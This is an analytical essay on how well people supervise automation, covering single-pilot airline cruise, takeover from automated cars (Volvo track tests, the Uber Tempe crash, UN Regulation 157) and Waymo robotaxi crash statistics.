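Neither experiment included a pilot who became incapacitated at the controls. In a separate 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Rutten and colleagues took this as the standard for any replacement for the other pilot.

One manufacturer has suggested regular checks by cabin crew, and the researchers give the example of a cockpit visit every 15 minutes. If an illness begins at a random moment between visits, the average delay before the next visit is 7.5 minutes, five times the benchmark. A brief visit might also miss a confused pilot who still answers routine questions, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. Software that looks for illogical commands has little to check in cruise, when pilots may give no commands for long periods. Cameras that track the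 eyelids can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may stop them from working. The researchers found no instrument that detects every form of incapacitation as well as a colleague does.

Subtle incapacitation seems to be far more common than sudden collapse. For pilots aged 55 to 65, the researchers put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at around one in a million, presumably per flight hour. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a much higher rate for subtle cases, based on a survey in which 4,161 pilots provided information on the subject. They had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot would be impaired in about one in 200 solo segments of two and a half hours. The figure is rough because the survey did not define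 the term and many of the cases were probably fatigue. It still suggests that a monitor that recognises only collapse would miss most cases of incapacitation.

After detection, the autopilot has to keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot can take over. If a sensor matched the colleague's detection time of 90 seconds and the sleeper needed the full 35 minutes to recover, the aircraft would fly for more than half an hour without a fit pilot. This is possible in steady cruise, but if a system failed or the aircraft met a storm during that time, someone who had just woken up would have to decide what to do.

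### One pilot for the whole flight

If the only pilot on board became incapacitated, the aircraft would have to land itself, and near the ground the incapacitation would have to be detected almost immediately. In American accident data for 1980 to 1989, 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely each time. The 32 cases among on-demand flights, such as charters, all involved a single pilot and resulted in 32 deaths. Some small aircraft can now land automatically when the pilot can't, so the difference might be smaller today.

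The researchers considered several replacements for the missing pilot. A trained flight attendant would have to keep up flying skills and be on every flight, including cargo flights. A pilot on the ground could watch several aircraft and help one in need, but this would require a secure and reliable radio link, and the ground pilot may be bored until a crisis. Giving each flight its own ground pilot would save no labour. The remaining option is automation that can fly the whole route, which would leave the person on board mainly to monitor it and make unexpected decisions. Operators at a NuScale plant would have a similar role, but their reactors can shut down and cool without help, while an aircraft in trouble still has to reach a runway.

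### Not shown to be as safe, or shown to be less safe

In June 2025 Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety with one pilot alone in cruise "can currently not be demonstrated". The main obstacles they named were incapacitation, sleep inertia and cross-checking, and they also listed fatigue and toilet breaks. They found several significant problems that manufacturers would have to solve before single-pilot flights, too.

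This conclusion is weaker than a finding that solo cruise is more dangerous, though the evidence does support that stronger finding for some functions. The researchers judged current sensors less accurate than a colleague at detecting illness and expected them to detect it later. They also found no replacement for the cross-check. Both functions would therefore get worse with today's equipment.

The evidence on sleep inertia is less settled. Published research finds impairment for up to 35 minutes after waking, but the woken crews in the A320 were not measurably slower at the urgent steps. No one estimated how the overall accident rate would change. The A350 trials had no comparison crews flying the same scenarios with two pilots throughout, so they can't show whether a normal crew would have noticed the Lisbon closure sooner. The team designed these trials to find problems rather than to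 measure how often they occur.

The conclusion is also about current cockpits. Manufacturers told the researchers that future aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, but did not give enough detail for anyone to judge them. A regulator can reasonably refuse permission on this basis, since the party proposing the change should supply the proof. The study is much less useful for predicting whether solo cruise will ever be safe enough.

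### The manufacturers, the pilots and the next step

Rouwhorst's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organisations consulted, along with two pilots' federations, the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA. The subject was so sensitive that the project dropped its plans for social media and stayed away from conferences.

Airbus has presented seven design aims for solo cruise, including managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, helping the pilot with system failures, limiting errors and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims match the gaps the study found quite closely, so the manufacturers and the researchers seem to agree about what the second pilot does, but they disagree about whether machines can do it soon.

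Pilots' unions doubt that machines can replace a colleague. The American union ALPA titled its 2019 white paper *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*. ALPA's website also carries a journal article by Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), who argue that the necessary sensors are either unavailable or too unreliable, and that data from today's long flights, which carry extra pilots, can't predict how boredom and sleep would affect a solo pilot. Unions have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, but EASA's own study supports the objections about both sensors and sleep.

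EASA has since turned its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit" for two-pilot flights, a change included in the 2025 edition of the European Plan for Aviation Safety. The smart cockpit would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and help prevent security threats. EASA will consider smaller crews only if the technology has first proved beneficial with two pilots on board.

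This order makes sense for the sensors, because the second pilot can be both the benchmark and the safeguard. Suppose a colleague misses one subtle case in 100 (an invented figure). By the rule of three, a sensor would have to catch about 300 cases in a row to show that it does as well. At the survey's rate of two cases per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 150,000 flight hours, which about 40 long-haul aircraft could fly in a year. Pilots would also have to report honestly that a colleague had dozed off or seemed confused. Flights with two alert pilots can't show how a pilot copes after two hours alone, so that would need a separate test in which the other pilot really sleeps and emergencies start before that pilot wakes.

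## Drivers who must take over from an automated car

A driver on a motorway may have three seconds to recover before anything irreversible happens, while a pilot who wakes during cruise usually has minutes. Drivers also get no training in taking over when their car's automation reaches its limits, and no examiner checks whether they can do it. Their duties depend mainly on whether they are allowed to look away from the road.

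### Six levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators use a six-level scale of driving automation published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The current edition is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Devices that only warn the driver fall outside the scale, and a car at any level may also have emergency braking. The columns below follow an older SAE summary sheet, *automated driving*.

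| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, within its operating limits | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, within its operating limits | System | System |
| 5 | System, everywhere | System | System |

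At Level 2 the driver must watch constantly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation* describes this driver as always ready to take control, with or without warning. UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems, treats the driver the same way. The system supports the driver without replacing them, so no responsibility passes to the car.

At Level 3 the driver may read or watch a film while the system drives, but must take over on request. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user". According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 edition of SAE's standard clarified this role and the possibility that a Level 3 car has some automated fallback.

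The two roles require different abilities. A Level 2 driver has to notice problems while monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, a job Bainbridge thought people do badly. A Level 3 driver has to rebuild situation awareness in seconds after thinking about something else. Level 3 is also harder for the machine, because it has to recognise every situation it can't handle, and do so early enough for a person to respond.

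A higher level of automation does not mean that a car can drive in more places. A Level 2 car may handle city junctions, while a Level 3 car may work only in motorway traffic jams.

### The Volvo track experiments

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied the Level 2 role in three experiments with 106 drivers. They tested whether people could supervise highly reliable but imperfect automation, and whether reminders and instructions would help. All six researchers worked for Volvo Cars.

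The second and third experiments, with 76 drivers, took place on a rural road at a test track near Gothenburg. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up in detail. A safety driver in the back seat of a Volvo XC90 controlled the car in place of the automation, an arrangement called a "Wizard of Oz" test. The car followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. A researcher, also in the back, triggered a reminder whenever the participant looked away from the road for too long or too often.

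The researchers varied three conditions:

- **Instructions.** In the second experiment, 16 drivers read moderately detailed instructions. In the third, 60 drivers had more detailed classroom training. Both groups learned that the system had limits and that they had to intervene when necessary, for example if an object lay in the lane.
- **Hands.** Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and got reminders if they let go for more than five seconds. The other 46 did not have to.
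- **Object.** Thirty drivers met a stationary car, which was actually a balloon, and 46 met a garbage bag.

After half an hour the car came over a crest, and the object was visible about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car soon blocked the view again, then suddenly left the lane when the object was about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, away. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h. The driver therefore had roughly 1.9 seconds ((60 − 24) / 19.4) to start braking, and probably a little longer to start steering.

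Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 39%) hit the object even though they had their eyes on it. The crash rate was similar whether or not drivers had their hands on the wheel, and whether the object was the car or the bag. Some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. Interviews afterwards fit this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues recount that 95% of those who crashed had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. About three-quarters had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, and drivers with high trust also tended to react later.

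The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on the crashes because the drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit a car may say "I thought it would stop" because that is the most natural excuse. Attention also mattered more than the phrase "eyes on the object" suggests. An analysis of the half hour before the event found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had low visual attention to the road. The reminders kept their eyes on the road much of the time, but apparently did not make them supervise the car.

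Testing on a closed track may have increased the crash rate, since participants could reasonably assume that the researchers would not let them get hurt. A stationary car led to about as many crashes as a bag did, so reluctance to swerve for a bag does not explain the result. Each driver met only one object, in a scenario built to be difficult, so the 28% figure does not estimate how often supervision fails on ordinary roads. The result does show that drivers can fail to supervise adequately even with careful instructions and working reminders.

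Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build cars that do not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver leads and the system only assists. The second option is a problem for carmakers who want to sell smooth automation, because every improvement gives drivers more reason to expect the car to act.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had the same role as a Level 2 driver, which was to watch constantly and intervene without being asked. The car was not a Level 2 product, because Uber was developing a system that would eventually need no driver.

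According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these classes several times. Each time it switched, it discarded the history of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for people who cross the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

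The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. They relied on the operator to act during the delay, but the system didn't alert the operator until it was over, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, so that two systems would not compete for the brakes.

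The operator of Uber's automated test car had a phone with her and spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It recorded its operators on camera, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

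Like Boeing, Uber relied on a person to guard against a known weakness in the machine, and nobody had measured how well people filled that role. The Uber operator wasn't looking at the road, whereas the drivers on Volvo's track were looking but waited for the car to act. A camera that tracks where the eyes point could have caught the Uber operator's inattention early in the trip.

The courts held the operator responsible. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

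### How UN Regulation 157 divides the work

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 cars and covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The lane-keeping system may work only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. The car must also lower its own maximum speed when the weather or its sensors require it.

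| Situation | What the system does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving within the limits | Drives, obeys traffic rules, copes with failures | Stays available, may take control at any time |
| Planned event, such as the motorway exit | Requests a takeover early enough to stop before the event | Takes over |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks or a storm | Requests a takeover when it detects the event | Takes over |
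| Imminent collision | Brakes hard or swerves by itself | Nothing required |
| No answer to a request | Slows down and stops, or moves to a safer place to stop | May still take over |

The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that a car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². The driver does not have to respond in these moments, when a person would be too slow. This division of work follows the speed criterion. A Level 3 driver would not have been the last defence against hitting the object on Volvo's track.

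When the system requests a takeover, any film or game on the car's own screens has to stop, and the signal has to become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin to stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin stopping at once. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that limit, for a total of 524 metres. A system that can't continue past a motorway exit therefore has to request a takeover at least half a kilometre before it. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres.

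The car also has to check that the driver is available. It monitors whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements and use of the controls. If it has not confirmed at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it has to warn the driver, and after 15 more seconds it has to request a takeover. These checks detect a driver who has fallen asleep or climbed into the back, but not how absorbed an awake driver is in an email, which is allowed at Level 3.

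Manufacturers demonstrate compliance through an audit of their safety approach, track tests and tests on public roads. These examine the car, and none seems to require a sample of ordinary drivers to take over from it. The regulation sets the car's standard by comparison with a "competent and careful human driver", but the person who has to take over may not be competent or careful.

The division of work also depends on the driver receiving the request to take over. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment with silent failures, in which the automation stopped without warning. Drivers made one trip in which they only had to watch the road and its message signs, and another in which they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, they took longer to regain control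 and the car left its lane more often. Regulation 157 requires the car to check itself continuously for failures, which reduces this risk only for failures that the check can detect.

Merat and Louw also ask whether a system that is working well should hand control to an impaired driver who requests it. Regulation 157 lets the driver override the system at any time. That rule makes sense if the driver has better judgment than the system, but a driver who has just woken up may not.

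### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports that studies' mean takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. Some studies count a hand on the wheel as the start of manual driving and others count the first real steering or braking, so differing definitions may explain part of the range.

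Take-over times also vary with the driver and the situation. A meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019) examined the effects of the time available, the driver's other task, the type of signal and the urgency. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that drivers differ even when they are doing the same other task, and that older drivers typically take longer than younger ones in the same conditions. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, with a long tail of slow cases, and argued that researchers should report the whole distribution.

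The average is easy to misuse. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes 2.72 seconds as generally considered the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely. But 2.72 seconds is a mean, and many drivers need longer. Suppose individual takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and follow a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale. (The mean comes from the review, and the rest is invented.) The results would be:

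| Time the car allows | Share of drivers who are too slow |
|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (the mean) | 40% |
| 5 seconds | 7% |
| 7.7 seconds | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% |

A designer who allowed only the mean takeover time would leave two drivers in five without enough time. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 are much better, but about one driver in 460 would still be too slow, so the car must also be able to stop itself. With the automated stop, a slow driver leads to an inconvenient stop more often than to a crash. But a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous too, and if a million cars each made one takeover request a day, more than 2,000 of them would start to stop there every day.

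*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* treats takeover time as the minimum that the time budget must cover, so even the right percentile of takeover time is only a lower limit. A driver may grab the wheel after two seconds without knowing that a lorry is alongside, and a measurement that ends at the first touch leaves out the time the driver needs to work out what is happening. A fast response can be worse than a slower one if the driver brakes or swerves before looking.

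### Simulators, test tracks and roads

Most evidence on takeovers comes from simulators, because researchers can repeat a dangerous scenario there without hurting anyone. According to the 2025 systematic review, takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. One source it cites covers 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, with mean times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. This range is narrower than the one across all studies, but that doesn't show that simulators exaggerate takeover times, since the situations and drivers also differed.

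Comparing driving in a simulator with driving a real car requires the same task in both, and few researchers have done this. On a test track, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, had 17 drivers meet roadworks four times: twice while driving by hand, once after a short period of automation and once after a long one. Simulator studies had found that people drive worse after automation, especially after a long period of it, but the researchers noted that nobody knew how far this applied to real driving. With 17 drivers, the study would detect a large effect but could easily miss a small one.

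Studies on public roads can also reveal behaviour that test-track studies may not. According to Chalmers, the university where Pipkorn was a doctoral student, her study on the E6 motorway near Gothenburg found that a takeover request can lead drivers to look away from the road just when they need to look at it. She recommended that the automation stay responsible for safety until it switches off, and preferably for some time afterwards.

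The largest recent road study supports that advice. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They excluded cases in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. These drivers took over without being asked, so they had no takeover time in the usual sense.

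Wang and Zhou then looked at time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was smaller in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

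This is partly because a gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. But it means that the most dangerous moment often comes after the handover, when the system has already stopped helping. The data contain only takeovers, so they can't show how often a driver should have intervened and didn't, which was the failure on Volvo's track. Drivers who install recording equipment and share their data may also be more attentive than most.

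Studies of Level 2 cars from 2025 and 2026 also give reason to doubt that a warning will let the driver take over in time. In real-vehicle tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars reached the limits of their steering and drifted out of the lane. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, so hardly any driver who waited for the signal could have responded in time. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) found that drivers reacted to hazards later and came closer to a collision when supervising a hands-off system than when driving by hand. Most anticipated the hazards when driving by hand.

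### Level 3 cars in 2026

Carmakers have moved away from Level 3 in Europe and the United States. Mercedes-Benz offered its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022, first up to 60 km/h in dense traffic and later up to 95 km/h. In the US it worked only in clear daylight, up to 40 mph, on certain motorways in California and Nevada. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American customers paid $2,500 a year on top of the price of the hardware. The updated S-Class and EQS went on sale without Drive Pilot, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Mercedes's technology chief admitted that the system had come too early. The company is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date.

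BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) cites high cost, weak demand and slow regulation as reasons. Only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have written the 130 km/h rules into national law. Liability also matters, because the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives, but the driver remains responsible at Level 2.

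The Level 3 models still cleared for sale seem to be two Chinese sedans, which the government approved in December 2025. According to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*, the Changan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and the Arcfox, from BAIC, at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* calls the approvals conditional and reports that officials are working on a second batch. Volkswagen has a test-only permit in Hefei, and TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports another test-only permit for BYD in December 2026.

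Instead, carmakers are selling more capable Level 2 systems, often called "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", which steer hands-free on motorways or handle city junctions while the driver watches. This makes commercial sense but is awkward for safety, because the driver keeps the supervising role that drivers performed poorly in Volvo's experiments, and the better system gives them more reason to trust it.

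### What regulators require of driver monitoring

Regulators have responded mainly by requiring cars to monitor the driver. UN Regulation 171 allows hands-free motorway driving at Level 2 only if the car monitors the driver constantly. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026 and requires automated vehicles to monitor whether the driver is available to take over. According to S&P Global, the US has never formally prohibited hands-free driving.

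China issued two mandatory standards in August 2026, one for Level 2 automation, effective January 2027, and one for Levels 3 and 4, effective July 2027. As background, City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes an October 2025 crash in which a Changan car in assisted mode hit a lorry that had broken down in its lane, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the official investigation blamed distraction and over-reliance on the system. Older systems often judged attention by small pulls on the steering wheel, which drivers could fake by hanging something on it.

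China's standard for Level 3 and 4 automated driving covers how the car monitors a driver's takeover and requires simulation, track tests and road tests, according to *Çin'in L3/L4 Otonom Sürüş Standardı Onaylandı*. Manufacturers will carry some of the legal responsibility at these levels and will have to validate any software update that affects automated driving.

Better monitoring would probably have caught the Uber operator and perhaps the Changan driver, since both had stopped supervising in a way that a camera can detect. It would have helped less with the 21 drivers on Volvo's track. They were looking in the right direction at the critical moment, and some had their hands on the wheel, so a camera would have detected nothing to warn them about.

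## Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

A driverless taxi has no driver whose attention could lapse, and its passengers have no duty to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. Its cars run at Level 4 of the SAE automation scale, so within their operating limits they don't rely on a person to take over if something goes wrong. The obvious test is whether the cars drive at least as well as the people they replace. Police forces have counted human crashes for decades, so driving has a much better human benchmark (measured human performance on the same task, used as the standard for a machine) than running a reactor or flying alone in cruise.

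### What the car does and what remote staff do

People still have a role in the service, but they work remotely. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies to describe this role, and Waymo explained the division of work in its reply letter.

| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Steering, braking and avoiding collisions | Car |
| Recognising that a situation is unclear and asking for help | Car |
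| Answering the question or suggesting a path | Remote assistant |
| Accepting or refusing the advice | Car |
| Finding a safe place to stop after a failure | Car |
| Dealing with crashes, police and towing | Senior remote team in the US |

Remote assistants wait in a pool rather than watching the cars, and the system sends each question from a car to someone certified for that type of question. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car resolves most questions itself before the answer arrives. Waymo has one tool for moving a car directly. It lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. In February 2026, Waymo said that nobody had ever used it outside training.

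About 70 assistants, about half of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They need a driving licence and a clean record, and they requalify every six months. Supervisors score them on correctness and how long they take, which could encourage quick answers. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it met the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

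Other companies make the same distinction. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Responding to the companies' replies, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the industry's safety practices a patchwork and criticised the companies for revealing so little about them.

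### Testing before service

Before a car carries passengers without a driver, its developer needs evidence of how it handles situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one vehicle in each with a simulated Waymo car. According to Waymo's safety data page, the simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

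The 82% is the more informative figure because many fatal crashes start with someone speeding, drunk or running a red light, and a machine that obeys the rules avoids causing those almost by definition. The reconstructions also include only crashes that people failed to avoid, so they contain no examples of situations that people handle easily and a machine might not.

Waymo also compares its cars with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON), a stricter standard than the average driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), and the car can brake at 8 m/s². Braking alone takes 11.2 metres. An attentive driver who starts braking after one second covers 13.4 metres first and stops with about 40 centimetres to spare. A distracted driver who needs two seconds hits the pedestrian at 30 mph. A machine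 that needs 1.5 seconds would hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph, a slower impact than the distracted driver's but a collision the attentive driver would have avoided.

Closed-course trials let engineers stage such conflicts with real cars and dummies and measure how the brakes and sensors perform. Simulation then varies the speeds and distances thousands of times, but any error in its model of the sensors or of how other people move carries over into the results. Driving on public roads with a trained specialist at the wheel exposes the system to situations nobody thought to stage. The specialist's interventions keep these trips safe but make them harder to interpret, since engineers have to work out what the car would have done otherwise.

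Waymo checks each new version of its software against its own acceptance criteria and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to release. Outsiders can't easily check this step, because the company sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them.

Early road results were also largely inconclusive. Waymo's *First million rider-only miles* (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police. With two events, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles. The American average in 2022 was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so the result was consistent with a car that crashes far less often than human drivers or about twice as often.

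### Counting crashes after launch

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares their number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the difference as a number and a percentage, from which the counts below are calculated. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exact and Waymo's count as Poisson-distributed.

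| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The human figures need several adjustments before this comparison is fair.

Crash counts for Waymo and for human drivers cover different events. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, however slight, while police never record most minor crashes by human drivers. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are less likely to go unrecorded.

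The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes also go unreported. Correcting for this means dividing the police count by 0.68. Without the correction, the human rate for any injury would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the rates for airbags and serious injuries, which, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are.

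Driverless taxis and human drivers also use different roads. The human benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, and Waymo's researchers weight it by where its taxis drive. For example, if people have two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and six downtown, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs, their average is 2.4. A taxi fleet that drives half its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.

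Waymo counts its own vehicles that crash, so the matching figure for human drivers is crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. A crash between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure makes its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

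Waymo's researchers published this method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and their latest peer-reviewed paper covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the paper's main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The newer company figures use the same method over nearly five times the distance, but no journal has reviewed them.

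The serious-injury result is the most impressive but the least certain, because it depends on three crashes. Waymo also uses police reports to classify crashes as serious, and marks the outcome as unknown when it can't get a report in time. Two more serious cases would lower the reduction to 91%, which would still be very good.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind, compared with an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts ignore fault, so they do not show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

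### How many miles would show a death rate

Americans die on the roads at a rate of about one per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet with no deaths in n miles has a 95% upper bound of 3/n on its death rate. A driverless fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the current one.

After 271.3 million miles without a death, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. At the human rate, we would expect about 2.7 deaths over that distance, and there would be none by chance about 7% of the time. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, its fleet should have passed 300 million miles before the end of August 2026.

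Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths on its data page because it considers the distance driven too short for a statistically significant result. Its three crashes involving a serious injury or death could include fatal ones, and each fatal crash would considerably increase the distance needed for the test.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for the upper bound to reach 1 per 100 million |
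|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Even 300 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no more deadly than the average driver. To show a death rate one-tenth of the human one, the fleet would need 3 billion miles without a death, which would take about 13 more years at 4 million miles a week. A safer car could also fail the test by bad luck, since someone else can crash into it.

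The human rate in this calculation is rough. It includes country roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little or nothing, and it counts deaths, while Waymo counts vehicles in fatal crashes. Many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles, so the human rate would be higher if it also counted vehicles, and the fleet would need somewhat fewer miles to match it.

Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software. Waymo pools them, as researchers did when they studied automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers, and recent miles weigh most because the fleet has grown so fast. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far, but the results are a weaker guide to next month's version, and testing each version for 300 million miles before release is not feasible. Injury crashes are therefore more useful for monitoring. Human drivers have one roughly every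 265,000 miles by the adjusted benchmark, so a deterioration would become visible within weeks.

### Stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around one. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop and then drive on, and updated the software by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, then told NHTSA of five more violations that month.

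By 1 December the school district had counted 20 cases of Waymo cars driving around stopped school buses since the start of the school year. It had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads around schools while children got on and off buses. Waymo refused and pointed to its low rate of injury crashes, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update.

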